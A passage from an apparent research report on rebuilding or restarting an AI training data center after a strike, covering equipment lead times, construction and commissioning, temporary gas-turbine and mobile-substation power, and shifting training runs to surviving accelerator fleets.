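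Many of the companies that publish lead times gain from long ones. Linesight sells procurement services, which are worth more when equipment is hard to get. IPS's *The Hidden Risk in Data Center Growth* (2026) warns of waits of 40 to more than 80 weeks and promotes equipment already in stock. Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues at Hunterbrook Media report waits of up to 107 weeks for generators from Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce. Hunterbrook's investment fund had bought shares in a rival, Generac, which benefits if buyers believe the waits are that long. The 107-week figure is probably still about right, because it nearly matches Linesight's.

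Manufacturers' earnings reports are better evidence of demand than of waiting times. Vertiv (2026), which makes UPSs and cooling equipment, reported third-quarter sales of $4.3 billion, up 61% from a year earlier. Its organic orders, which exclude the effect of acquisitions, more than doubled. But 张 points out in *AI液冷龙头Vertiv Q3营收同比增长61%，订单增速超100%，盘前暴涨超15%* that Vertiv did not publish its total backlog with these results.

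A backlog can grow without making customers wait longer. Eaton (2026), a large maker of switchgear, reported that the backlog of its electrical business in the Americas rose 33% in a year, while organic sales rose 22%. At the current rate of sales, Eaton would take only about 9% longer to clear its backlog than it would have a year earlier (1.33 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 1.09). That increase may come partly from customers ordering further ahead.

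Replacing one destroyed site would add little to this demand. At the construction costs that Song and colleagues list, a 500 MW site costs $5 billion to $6 billion without its accelerators. Linesight estimates that equipment with long lead times makes up 35 to 40% of the capital cost of such projects. That is roughly $2 billion across all suppliers, or about half of what Vertiv alone sells in a quarter.

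### Switchgear and breakers

High-voltage breakers stand outdoors near the main transformers. A short circuit can raise the current to many times its normal level. A protective relay detects the fault, and the breaker cuts off the current within a fraction of a second. The grid company won't connect the site without a working breaker, because a fault could destroy a transformer that the owner had waited two years for. Medium-voltage switchgear does the same job further inside the campus, in rows of steel cabinets that feed the pods.

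At the end of 2023, high-voltage breakers took an average of 151 weeks to arrive, compared with 127 weeks for power transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie. The wait for breakers had more than doubled in a year. Newer figures are less specific. The National Law Review cites a July 2026 report by CoBank, a cooperative bank that lends to utilities, which found that some grid equipment that once took less than a year had taken three or four years. Rystad Energy wrote in May 2026 that equipment for grid projects was still two to three years behind schedule in some markets. E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* reports a newer Wood Mackenzie range of 18 to 36 months, but it combines several kinds of power equipment. A planner should therefore request quotes for breakers and transformers on the same day, rather than assume the breakers will be ready first.

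Terrapin's lead times for medium-voltage switchgear are about twice Linesight's. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says only that critical equipment takes more than 50 weeks in some cases, which doesn't resolve the difference. Linesight's range covers standardized equipment, including low-voltage switchgear, and its clients may include large buyers with standing agreements. Terrapin's orders may be smaller or more varied. An owner that uses one standard design at all its sites could reasonably plan on 40 weeks, while an owner with a one-off design should allow up to 80.

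The owner has several ways to shorten this wait:

- **Reuse what survives.** Medium-voltage switchgear consists of separate cabinets joined by copper bars. If a fire ruins three cabinets out of twelve, crews may be able to remove them and reconnect the rest.
- **Run with less redundancy.** Many sites have two supply paths to each hall. The owner can feed two halls from the surviving equipment of one, and restore the second path later.
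- **Buy surplus stock.** Resellers hold unused and refurbished switchgear. The voltage, current rating and fault rating all have to match, and the owner should test the equipment before relying on it.
- **Buy from China.** Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers are quietly relieving shortages of high-end equipment in the United States, and that xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. The August 2026 executive order on grid equipment could block such purchases at 69 kilovolts and above.

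If the foundations and cable routes survive, crews need roughly two to six weeks to place and connect a row of medium-voltage cabinets and another two to four to test it. They apply a high voltage to check the insulation, measure how fast each breaker opens, and feed simulated fault currents to the relays. Engineers may also have to recalculate the relay settings. A replacement transformer with a different impedance changes the size of a fault current, so the old settings might cut off the wrong part of the site or react too slowly.

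### UPSs, batteries and generators

The batteries in a training cluster supply power until the generators start, and they can also steady the site's demand for power. Thousands of accelerators pause and resume work together, so power use can swing sharply within seconds. *Cummins Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (Benzinga, 2026) describes a large battery system that Cummins will supply to an American data center partly to manage these swings. An owner who leaves out the generators may therefore still need the batteries.

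Generators have become much harder to get. Linesight put the lead time for large units in the Americas at 60 to 70 weeks in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, and it expects little improvement soon. Cummins, a major manufacturer, said in November that its North American sales of power generation equipment had grown by 22% but fallen short of its expectations because supply problems limited shipments. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than a dealer's warning, since companies don't like to tell investors about missed sales. Cummins expected to make up most of the shortfall by the end of the year. It has opened a factory in Wisconsin that will more than double its capacity to make cooling systems for generators.

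Buying in Asia may not be faster. Linesight (2026) reported in July that UPSs in the Asia-Pacific region often take more than a year to arrive, and some generators take almost two years.

In Data Center Frontier's *Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy*, a Generac executive claims that the company can deliver bare generators in 30 to 35 weeks and weatherproof ones in under 50, a third of the time its established rivals need. Compared with the rivals' longest wait of 107 weeks, the claimed ratio is about right for bare units, which the owner has to house, but weatherproof units take nearly half as long. This is a sales claim, but buyers can request a quotation for free.

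**Smaller generators.** Global Power Supply lists lead times of 12 to 30 weeks for diesel generators of up to 600 kW. Backing up a whole site with them is impractical. A 2.5 MW pod draws up to about 3.5 MW including cooling and losses, so it would need six generators. The 200 pods in the Argonne laboratory's 500 MW layout would need 1,200. But the owner could back up only the pumps, controls, storage and parts of the network. If these used 5% of the site's 700 MW peak (an invented share), 59 generators would be enough.

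If the transformers survive but all the switchgear and generators have to be replaced, the owner could restart the site before the generators arrive. If the switchgear takes 40 weeks and the generators 105, this would bring the site back 15 months sooner. Training would lose little time to grid failures. Three failures a year, each setting training back 12 hours including the repeated work and the restart, would add up to 36 hours, or 0.4% of the year. The batteries would need to keep the coolant pumps running long enough for the accelerators to shut down safely.

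This option suits a training cluster better than a cloud service that has promised its customers constant availability. Koppelman and colleagues report that some states are starting to require large data center operators to install backup generators, so this option may not always be legal.

Once the equipment is on site, crews can install UPS modules and batteries for a hall in about four to eight weeks. Installing a generator's foundation, fuel lines, exhaust and controls usually takes a few weeks, and crews can work on several generators at once. Testing a group of pods then takes another two to four weeks. Engineers run the generators under load, check that the batteries last as long as they should, and confirm that the transfer switches move the load in both directions.

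### Cooling plant

Chillers and cooling towers have caused fewer delays than electrical equipment. Linesight found that lead times in the United States and Canada were stable at about 26 to 40 weeks in early 2026, though still above normal. Prices of conventional cooling equipment were on course to rise only 10 to 12% between early 2024 and late 2026, which also suggests that supply is tight but not severely short. Linesight reports that chiller lead times in the Asia-Pacific region are often more than a year.

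Liquid-cooled racks also need coolant distribution units (CDUs). A CDU is a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger, which moves heat from the racks' clean coolant to the building's water without mixing the two. If a CDU fails, the racks it serves have to stop within moments.

There seems to be no independent figure for CDU lead times, and the available evidence is less reassuring than the figures for chillers. Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector* reports that 83% of experts surveyed by Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, thought the supply chain was not well equipped to deliver advanced cooling for high-density sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues also expect one type of cooling equipment to become the next big bottleneck, but they will name it only to people who contact their sales team. A planner should get a quotation for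 CDUs early and not assume that they will arrive with the chillers.

If the owner buys Vera Rubin racks, which can be cooled with warm water, dry coolers (large radiators with fans) could replace some of the chillers in many climates. The network and storage equipment would still need cooler air. Surviving chillers can support part of the load, and more of it in winter. The owner could also rent chillers on trailers. Elon Musk has said that xAI rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States for the first Colossus. If that is roughly right, two owners would struggle to rent enough at the same time.

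The owner should decide which accelerators to buy before ordering cooling plant. Core Scientific, a data center company, said its campus in Denton, Texas, was delayed partly because changes to Nvidia's GB200 system forced the company to redesign the infrastructure.

A crane can lift a chiller into place in a day, but installing the pipes, pumps, wiring and controls for a hall usually takes two or three months. Crews then test the pipes under pressure, flush out dirt and welding debris, and fill them with treated coolant. This takes perhaps two to four weeks, or longer if the water keeps coming out dirty. They have to finish flushing before they connect the racks.

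### How fast a building can go up

Published construction times range from four months to more than four years, largely because companies and researchers start counting at different points.

| Project | Counting starts at | Already in place | Counting stops at | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Colossus, Memphis | Start of work, about May 2024 | An empty factory with some grid power | 100,000 accelerators online | 122 days |
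| Colossus 2, first stage | Land clearing, February 2025 | A building next to the cleared land | First 239 MW in place | About 7.5 months |
| Stargate, Abilene, first phase | Groundbreaking, June 2024 | Land and an approved grid connection | Chips running | About 13 months |
| Typical US project | Project approval | Often some equipment on order | Chips running | About 24 months |
| New site from nothing | Purchase of the land | Nothing | Delivery of the data center | Can exceed 4 years |

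Musk announced the 122-day figure at the start of September 2024, which puts the start of work in early May. xAI took over a disused Electrolux appliance factory, so it had walls, a roof, a strong floor and road access on the first day. The factory's grid connection was far too small, and xAI ran much of the cluster on gas turbines at first. The count probably also leaves out the time xAI spent looking for a building and arranging to buy the accelerators. The 122 days are a good guide to how fast an owner can fit out a sound, empty hall when the equipment is available, but not to how long it takes to replace a collapsed one.

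Abilene began on open land where a campus was already planned. Lancium, which prepares sites with grid connections for large power users, had announced the campus in 2021, and the developer Crusoe started building the first phase in June 2024. The project would be about three times as long if counted from Lancium's announcement instead of the start of construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues cite the figure of more than four years from land purchase to delivery when warning about new developers who promise a data center within a year. For example, they report that the developer Cloudburst broke ground on a 50 MW phase in San Marcos, Texas, in November 2025 but had not started on the building's shell by June 2026.

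In 2025, Meta began housing accelerators in light, tent-like halls. The research company SemiAnalysis reported at the time that these halls used prefabricated power and cooling modules and had no diesel generators. This design avoids much of the wait for a conventional building shell and all of the wait for generators. Meta's target date for its Ohio cluster was 2026, but that date is for a whole campus, so it can't be used to tell how long one tent takes to build. Tents also protect equipment less well from weather and debris, which could matter after an attack.

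**Prefabrication.** Knuhtsen and colleagues say that prefabricated modules relieve shortages of both equipment and labor, because factory workers do much of the assembly. But Linesight's lead time for prefabricated cooling modules rose from about 32 weeks in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and it says that electrical modules can't arrive much sooner because each one depends on several scarce parts. They can both be right, because a module saves time on site even if the factory has to wait for its breakers. Prefabrication therefore helps most when construction workers are the main shortage.

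### What a struck site skips and what it adds

The owner of a struck site already has the land and, usually, permission to use it for a data center. Keeping the grid connection may save the most time. The property company CBRE found that connections commonly take two to four years in the main US markets, according to Area Development, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas. If the grid company's lines and substation survive, the owner can keep its connection while it rebuilds. It should get this confirmed in writing, since its agreement with the grid company may not guarantee the capacity through a long outage.

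Some permits may need renewing. The new building has to meet the current building code, and replacement generators may need a new air permit. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause new data center construction, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted pauses, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A pause could stop a rebuild, depending on its wording.

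The strike adds other work before construction can start:

| Task | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Search for unexploded munitions, official investigation | Days to several weeks |
| Structural survey | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Insurers' inspection | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Removal of debris | 1 to 4 months |
| Clean-up of contaminated soil and surfaces | 1 to 6 months |

These are planning figures, and much of the work can overlap. Crews must not clear debris that investigators or insurers still need to examine, so the owner should photograph everything and agree with them early about what it may move. The owner may need the evidence for a claim against its insurer or for government compensation, even if the policy excludes war damage.

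The structural survey matters because a frame can remain standing after a fire and still be unsafe. Steel loses about half its strength at roughly 600°C and may stay bent after it cools. Heat also cracks concrete and can weaken the steel bars inside it. Engineers take samples, measure how far beams have sagged, and pay particular attention to the floor, because a loaded GB200 rack weighs well over a tonne and a floor strong enough for an office might not hold rows of them.

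Contamination comes from burnt batteries, diesel, coolant, soot and firefighting foam. Some foams contain PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that are expensive to remove from soil and groundwater. Contaminated water may also spread into halls the fire never reached.

If the frame and floor pass the survey, repairs to the roof, walls and services might take three to six months. After a total loss, the owner might need two to four months to clear the site, six to nine to build a new shell and four to six to fit it out, for a total of 12 to 19 months. An owner that matched the pace of Colossus 2 could have a first hall ready about ten months after the strike. These times are shorter than the average wait for a power transformer, so the building is likely to determine the recovery date only if the main transformers survive or the owner has spares.

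### Commissioning, hall by hall

The industry usually divides commissioning into five levels of tests:

1. The manufacturer tests each machine at the factory.
2. Crews inspect it on delivery and check that they have installed it correctly.
3. Technicians start each machine on its own.
4. Engineers test whole systems, such as the chillers with their pumps and controls, at different loads.
5. They test everything together. They run the hall at full load, cut the grid supply on purpose, and check that the batteries, generators and cooling all respond in the right order.

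Engineers run these tests in order because each level depends on the one before. A chiller can't start without power and water. A test of the switch from grid to generator needs both supplies, and the final test needs every system in the hall. To avoid risking the accelerators, engineers use load banks, which are large heaters that draw as much power as the racks would. Liquid-cooled halls need load banks that heat the coolant too. If the final test exposes a fault, the engineers fix it and repeat the tests that the repair affects.

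The last three levels of commissioning take about two to three months for a large hall. Several pods can go through the earlier levels at the same time, but only if there are enough technicians and load banks. McKinsey lists a lack of skilled workers to install, test and commission equipment among the causes of delay. After an attack on several sites, the owners would compete for these workers as well as for equipment. A site without generators can skip part of the final test at first but must repeat the test when the generators arrive.

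The owner can open a finished hall while crews work on the others. Suppose a site has five 100 MW halls and one team that finishes commissioning a hall each month. If every hall opens as soon as it is ready, the first runs for four months before the fifth opens, the second for three, and so on. If the owner instead waited for the whole site, they would lose 1,000 MW-months of computing, the same as two months at the full 500 MW.

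The parts that all the halls share, including the main substation and usually some of the cooling plant, have to come first. Each hall also needs its own isolating switches, so crews can work safely next door, and barriers to keep construction dust out of the equipment. A training run can expand into a new hall by stopping at a checkpoint and restarting on more accelerators, if the network between the halls is ready.

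## Restarting on temporary power

A strike may destroy a site's substation but leave its halls and accelerators intact. New high-voltage transformers could then take two years or more to arrive, but the owner can resume training much sooner if it finds another way to get power. The owner could use whatever power the grid can still deliver, borrow mobile substations or generate its own electricity. xAI started both of its Memphis clusters on trailer-mounted gas turbines.

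### What the grid can still deliver

Some sites have a second, smaller grid connection or are near a substation that serves local homes and businesses. A site needs up to about 1.4 MW for each megawatt of computing, so a spare 40 MW from either source would run about 29 MW of computing. That is too little for a frontier training run, but it would keep storage and cooling working while engineers test the accelerators.

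The standby generators may have survived too. By the Argonne counting rule, a 300 MW site has 120 of them, enough to power the whole site. At full load they would burn roughly 700,000 gallons of diesel a day, or about 90 tanker loads, and air permits usually limit their running hours, so they are more useful for the first days than for longer operation.

A new substation can sometimes open sooner than transformer lead times suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that the Memphis utility had to schedule a new substation, paid for by xAI, to supply the first 150 MW to the original Colossus. The site was drawing 150 MW through it by 1 May 2025, less than a year after the project was announced, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The average wait for a power transformer was then more than two years, so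 the utility or xAI probably had access to units already in stock or on order.

### Mobile substations

A mobile substation is a transformer and its switchgear mounted on trailers. It can temporarily replace a destroyed substation if the transmission line still works. Utilities own most of them and use them during maintenance and after equipment failures. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Mobile Transformer and Substation Report*, a study for Congress, gives a deployment time of roughly 12 to 24 hours. The equipment can be deployed that quickly, but a data center that has never prepared a connection point should expect to wait longer.

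The largest transformers also take longer to deploy. ABB's *Mobilizing transformers* describes a 400-kilovolt mobile transformer for Spain's grid operator and says the design cuts the response time from weeks or months to 10 to 15 days, including transport. In a 2012 demonstration, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three 345-kilovolt transformers from St. Louis to Houston and energized them in under a week, but the crews had prepared for the move.

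Road limits on weight and size restrict how much power a mobile substation can handle. IEEE's *Mobile Substation Presentation* (2015) gives a usual maximum of 60 MVA, with lower ratings for units built to work at several voltages because they are heavier. The American manufacturer Delta Star now lists units of up to 133 MVA and 345 kilovolts on its product page, *Mobile Transformers*. The table uses the earlier allowance of 1.5 MVA per megawatt of computing and adds one spare.

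| Computing to restore | Capacity needed | 60 MVA units | 133 MVA units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 150 MVA | 4 | 3 |
| 300 MW | 450 MVA | 9 | 5 |
| 500 MW | 750 MVA | 14 | 7 |

An owner could plausibly borrow three or four units with the right voltages, but nine would be much harder to find because utilities keep them for their own emergencies. If an attack also damaged public substations, hospitals and waterworks would presumably get the available units first.

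### Generating electricity on site

The owner can also rent or buy generators. The output of the trailer turbines below comes from state records of xAI's units, and the other figures are rough planning estimates. Costs include buying and installing the equipment.

| Type | Output per unit | Delivery | Fuel | Air permit | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted gas turbines | 13 to 30 MW | Weeks to months if rented, 1 to 3 years if new | Gas, often diesel too | Needed, though some states have exempted temporary units | $1,000 to $2,000 |
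| Reciprocating engines | 1 to 20 MW | Weeks to months for small rentals, 1 to 3 years for large new units | Gas or diesel | Needed, usually with exhaust treatment | $1,500 to $2,500 |
| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW, installed in groups | 3 to 12 months | Gas | Often simpler, because they burn no fuel | $3,000 to $5,000 |
| Large gas turbines | 100 MW or more | 3 to 5 years or more | Gas | Full permit | $2,000 to $3,000 |

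Large turbines will rarely arrive in time. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some of them at more than five years. Reciprocating engines use less gas than trailer turbines, but the owner needs more of them for the same output. Fuel cells may be the fastest new equipment to get running. Their main American supplier, Bloom Energy, said in 2025 that it could power an entire data center for Oracle within 90 days, although demand has grown since then.

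Cost is unlikely to rule out any of these options. A 300 MW site needs 420 MW at its peak, which would cost $840 million at $2,000 per kilowatt. The site's accelerators would cost about $12 billion at Nvidia's price for Vera Rubin equipment. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, disclosed nearly $3 billion of spending on gas turbines for its data centers, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*.

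### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI began installing turbines at the original Colossus soon after announcing the project in June 2024. Aerial photographs showed 35 of them in April 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center represents opponents of the turbines in court, but it also has thermal images that showed more than 30 of them running. Once the new substation opened, xAI started to remove about half of the turbines and kept the rest until a second substation was ready.

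On 16 July 2025, an xAI affiliate bought the site of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, for Colossus 2. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists every trailer turbine there, with its arrival date and expected output.

| Arrival dates | Turbines | Output added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 29 August 2025 | 18 | 364 MW | 364 MW |
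| 30 November 2025 to 6 January 2026 | 9 | 141 MW | 505 MW |
| 24 March to 10 June 2026 | 33 | 927 MW | 1,432 MW |
| 9 to 15 July 2026 | 9 | 270 MW | 1,702 MW |

The turbines would have started producing power some time after they arrived. Epoch AI's satellite record shows the first 239 MW of computing in place by mid-October 2025, three months after the land purchase. xAI had about 1.5 MW of turbines per megawatt of computing both then and when the site reached 946 MW in June 2026. Estimated peak demand is 1.4 MW per megawatt of computing, so xAI seems to have kept only a small reserve.

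Most owners would struggle to match this speed. The old power plant site probably already had a gas supply, and some of the first turbines may have come from the original Colossus, where xAI was removing them that summer. xAI has also taken many trailer turbines off the rental market, though it is now giving them up. Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reported the first shutdowns at the end of August. The 11 turbines due to retire that month had an expected output of 273 MW, more than enough for a 100 MW restart elsewhere. The company plans to remove all 69 by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, according to SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026).

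In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that the turbines were "mobile sources", which need no air permit, as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that even portable turbines need permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April.

In an order of 30 July 2026, the state declared that the turbines had not broken its permit rules. It also let 13 of those with the best emission controls stay past 12 months, until the end of the year, because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case and called the data center "a matter of paramount national security". The judge let the department join the case but refused to dismiss it, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration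 request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's own request for dismissal. Engadget's *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution* reports that she rejected the argument that the turbines were mobile. She had not yet decided whether to order an immediate shutdown.

Another owner would be unwise to rely on the same exemption. Getting a permit is slow, though. It took about six months for the 15 turbines at the original Colossus and about seven for the 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. Mississippi's permit board upheld the Southaven permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). However, xAI kept using trailer turbines for more than a year during the dispute, so it has lost little training time to the legal risk so far.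 Regulators might be more lenient after an attack, but the Justice Department's failure to stop the lawsuit suggests that federal support doesn't guarantee protection from legal challenges.

### Why training is hard to power without the grid

*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of rack power supply, reports that an H100's power use drops by about 80% almost instantly each time the accelerators in a training run pause together to exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to power swings about once a second.

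On a large grid, hundreds of generators share each change. On an isolated site, a few turbines have to absorb all of it. When the load drops, a turbine still gets the same amount of fuel for a moment, so it speeds up and the frequency of the current rises. The initial rate of change is roughly

$$\frac{df}{dt} \approx \frac{\Delta P \times f_0}{2HS}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in load, $f_0$ is the normal frequency (60 hertz in the United States) and $S$ is the combined rating of the turbines. $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply full output.

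If 300 MW of computing drops by 80%, or 240 MW, on a site with 17 turbines of 25 MW each and an inertia constant $H$ of 2.5 seconds, the frequency rises by almost 7 hertz per second. A half-second pause in computing would raise it by more than 3 hertz, and protective relays might well disconnect the turbines before then. The real rise would be smaller because the servers' power supplies smooth out part of the drop in load, but the turbines would go through the same change again about a second later.

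These swings also damage equipment. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, a Bloomberg article that Fortune republished in August, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts. One of them, who was not named, said that gas turbines at Colossus had developed cracks, and that batteries were then installed to smooth the swings and reduce strain on the turbines. No second source is given for this claim, and SpaceX did not respond to questions. But other interviewees described cracked turbines at smaller data centers in Britain and broken cranks in gas engines, so the problem itself seems real.

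A battery can keep the load on the turbines steady by discharging while the accelerators calculate and charging while they pause. If the calculations and pauses are equally long, the example site needs a battery that can charge and discharge at about 120 MW. Each half-second pulse moves only about 17 kilowatt-hours, roughly a quarter of the capacity of an electric car's battery, so smoothing the load requires little storage despite the high power. The battery needs more storage if it must also cover a turbine failure.

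The original Colossus had 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries by May 2025, and Electrek later counted 168 units at the Memphis facility. A battery that cycles once a second goes through more than 86,000 small cycles a day. This may explain why, according to Malik, some operators have had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. An owner should ask suppliers for a warranty that covers such frequent cycling.

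Operators can also keep demand steady with software that makes the accelerators do pointless calculations during the pauses, but this wastes fuel. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks don't coincide. This could work well on a site with many jobs, but it would do little for one training run that uses every accelerator.

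### A 300 MW site that has lost its substation

Suppose a site with 300 MW of computing has intact halls, accelerators and cooling but no substation. Its owner wants to restore 100 MW first and then the rest, using 25 MW trailer turbines, about the average size in Southaven. These turbines use about 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, and a cubic foot of gas contains about 1,000 Btu. An electrical load of $L$ megawatts therefore requires about $0.24L$ million cubic feet of gas a day.

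| | 100 MW of computing | 300 MW of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Peak electrical load | 140 MW | 420 MW |
| Turbines needed | 6 | 17 |
| Turbines including spares | 8 | 20 |
| Gas per day at peak load | 34 million cubic feet | 101 million cubic feet |

Spare turbines matter more as the number of turbines grows. If each turbine works 95% of the time (an invented figure) and failures are independent, the chance that all 17 are working at a given moment is 42%. With 20 turbines on site, the chance that at least 17 are working is 98%.

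The gas for full load would cost about $400,000 a day at $4 per million Btu. The accelerators lose more than $6 million of value a day if their $12 billion cost is spread over five years, so it makes sense to run them even on expensive fuel.

The next table gives an invented but plausible timetable. It assumes that training speed is proportional to the computing in use.

| Months after the strike | Power supply | Computing | Share of normal training speed |
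|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Standby generators for essential systems | None | 0% |
| 0.5 to 2 | Small grid connection, 40 MW | 29 MW | 10% |
| 2 to 5 | 8 turbines, or 4 mobile substations of 60 MVA | 100 MW | 33% |
| From 5 | 20 turbines, or 9 mobile substations | 300 MW | 100% |

On this timetable, the owner loses just under four months' worth of full-speed training. If it waited 25 months for permanent transformers, as in the earlier example, it would lose all 25 months. If it never got beyond 100 MW of temporary power, it would lose about 17 months by the time the transformers were working.

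During the 100 MW stage, the owner may be able to do more training by limiting the power of each accelerator, because speed usually falls by a smaller percentage than power. If a 25% cut in power reduced speed by 10%, the same supply could run a third more accelerators and do about 20% more training.

### What can stop the restart

At full load, the turbines would burn more gas than half a million average American homes use. A data center that has only used gas for heating won't have a big enough pipeline, and building a new one can take years. If the turbines can burn diesel, about 30 tanker trucks a day could supply the 100 MW stage, but full load would take about 90. Before renting any turbines, the owner should ask the pipeline company how much gas it can deliver and at what pressure.

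Each turbine needs a breaker, cables and controls that match its output to that of the others. If the strike destroyed the site's medium-voltage switchgear along with the substation, the turbines could sit unused for the 40 to 80 weeks it takes to get new switchgear. Some rental turbines come with their own switchgear, which could make them worth a much higher price.

**Cooling.** The outdoor cooling plant may be damaged even if the halls are intact. In hot weather, the chillers need more power while the turbines produce less. The expected turbine outputs in Southaven are for a temperature of 59°F (15°C). If a heatwave cut output by 15%, the example site would need all 20 turbines to reach 420 MW, leaving no spares. The turbines may need water too. In Southaven, 55 of the 69 use purified water to control emissions.

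Even if a state agrees to treat trailer turbines as mobile, a 12-month limit runs out long before the average new transformer arrives. The owner should therefore apply for a longer permit in the first weeks after the strike, before the turbines arrive.

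## Moving the work to accelerators that survive

Temporary power only helps if the accelerators at the site still work. If they don't, the quickest way to resume training is usually to move the run to another data center, where the machines already have power, cooling and a network. The project has to move its files and software and take over machines that others are using. This can take days or weeks, while getting new accelerators takes about half a year even for a favoured buyer.

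### The American fleet

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold accelerators equal to about 20 million H100s worldwide, and about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year, and the same growth in 2026 would bring the total to roughly 50 million by the end of that year. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

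Combining these figures gives an estimate of about 37 million H100-equivalents in the American fleet, of which perhaps 30 million are running. The inputs are themselves estimates, so the total could easily be off by a third. Even so, Colossus 2, with 1.1 million, is only about 3% of the fleet. Losing it would be a disaster for its owner, but the country would still have plenty of other accelerators.

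Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them TPUs, Google's own accelerators, while the other four relied mostly on Nvidia.

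The companies that train the leading models often own few accelerators. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its machines. Together, the five used less than half of the world's running capacity. Most of the rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems and other AI work.

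The share of computing capacity held outside the leading laboratories may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the world's capacity and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. A project that lost a cluster then would have much less capacity to rent from anyone but its rivals.

A large training run also needs many accelerators in one place. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest American sites. The first six are projections for later in 2026, made in early June.

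| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,100,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 1,000,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,000,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 820,000 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 740,000 |
| Madison, Mississippi | Amazon | Anthropic | 510,000 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 |
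| Pryor (North) | Google | Google DeepMind | 310,000 |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 280,000 |

If OpenAI lost Abilene, the two Fairwater sites combined would have more computing power than the lost cluster, but OpenAI shares them with Microsoft and they are already in use. SpaceXAI would be in a weaker position if it lost Colossus 2, because Colossus 1 has only about a quarter of the capacity and SpaceXAI has rented all of it to Anthropic. If the rebuild took twelve months and SpaceXAI got Colossus 1 back after three, a long training run would still be set back by almost ten months.

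No good figure exists for how the whole fleet divides between training and serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between research and development (which includes training) and running models for users. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A laboratory in this position could free many accelerators by pausing experiments before reducing service to customers.

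### From the last checkpoint to a running job

The project first chooses a site. The choice depends on the type and number of accelerators there, how they are connected, and who is using them. A site's total megawatts are a poor guide to these details, because a large campus may consist of separate clusters for different customers.

Next, the site's operator frees the machines. Experiments can stop at a checkpoint within minutes. Cloud companies sell cheap "spot" capacity that they can take back at short notice (two minutes at Amazon), but customers with reserved machines have contracts. If the machines are serving users, the operator has to send requests elsewhere or accept slower service.

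Copying the checkpoint is usually quick. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a checkpoint might take up 14 terabytes, including the data needed to resume training. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 20 minutes. A text dataset of 120 terabytes would take under three hours, but 10 petabytes of video would take more than nine days. A project can avoid that delay by storing its data at the second site in advance.

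Engineers then adapt the software. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so they divide it among many, and the best division depends on the memory and network at the site. If the new accelerators are the same type and connected the same way, the old settings may work almost unchanged. Moving to a different chip family requires new low-level code for the most demanding calculations.

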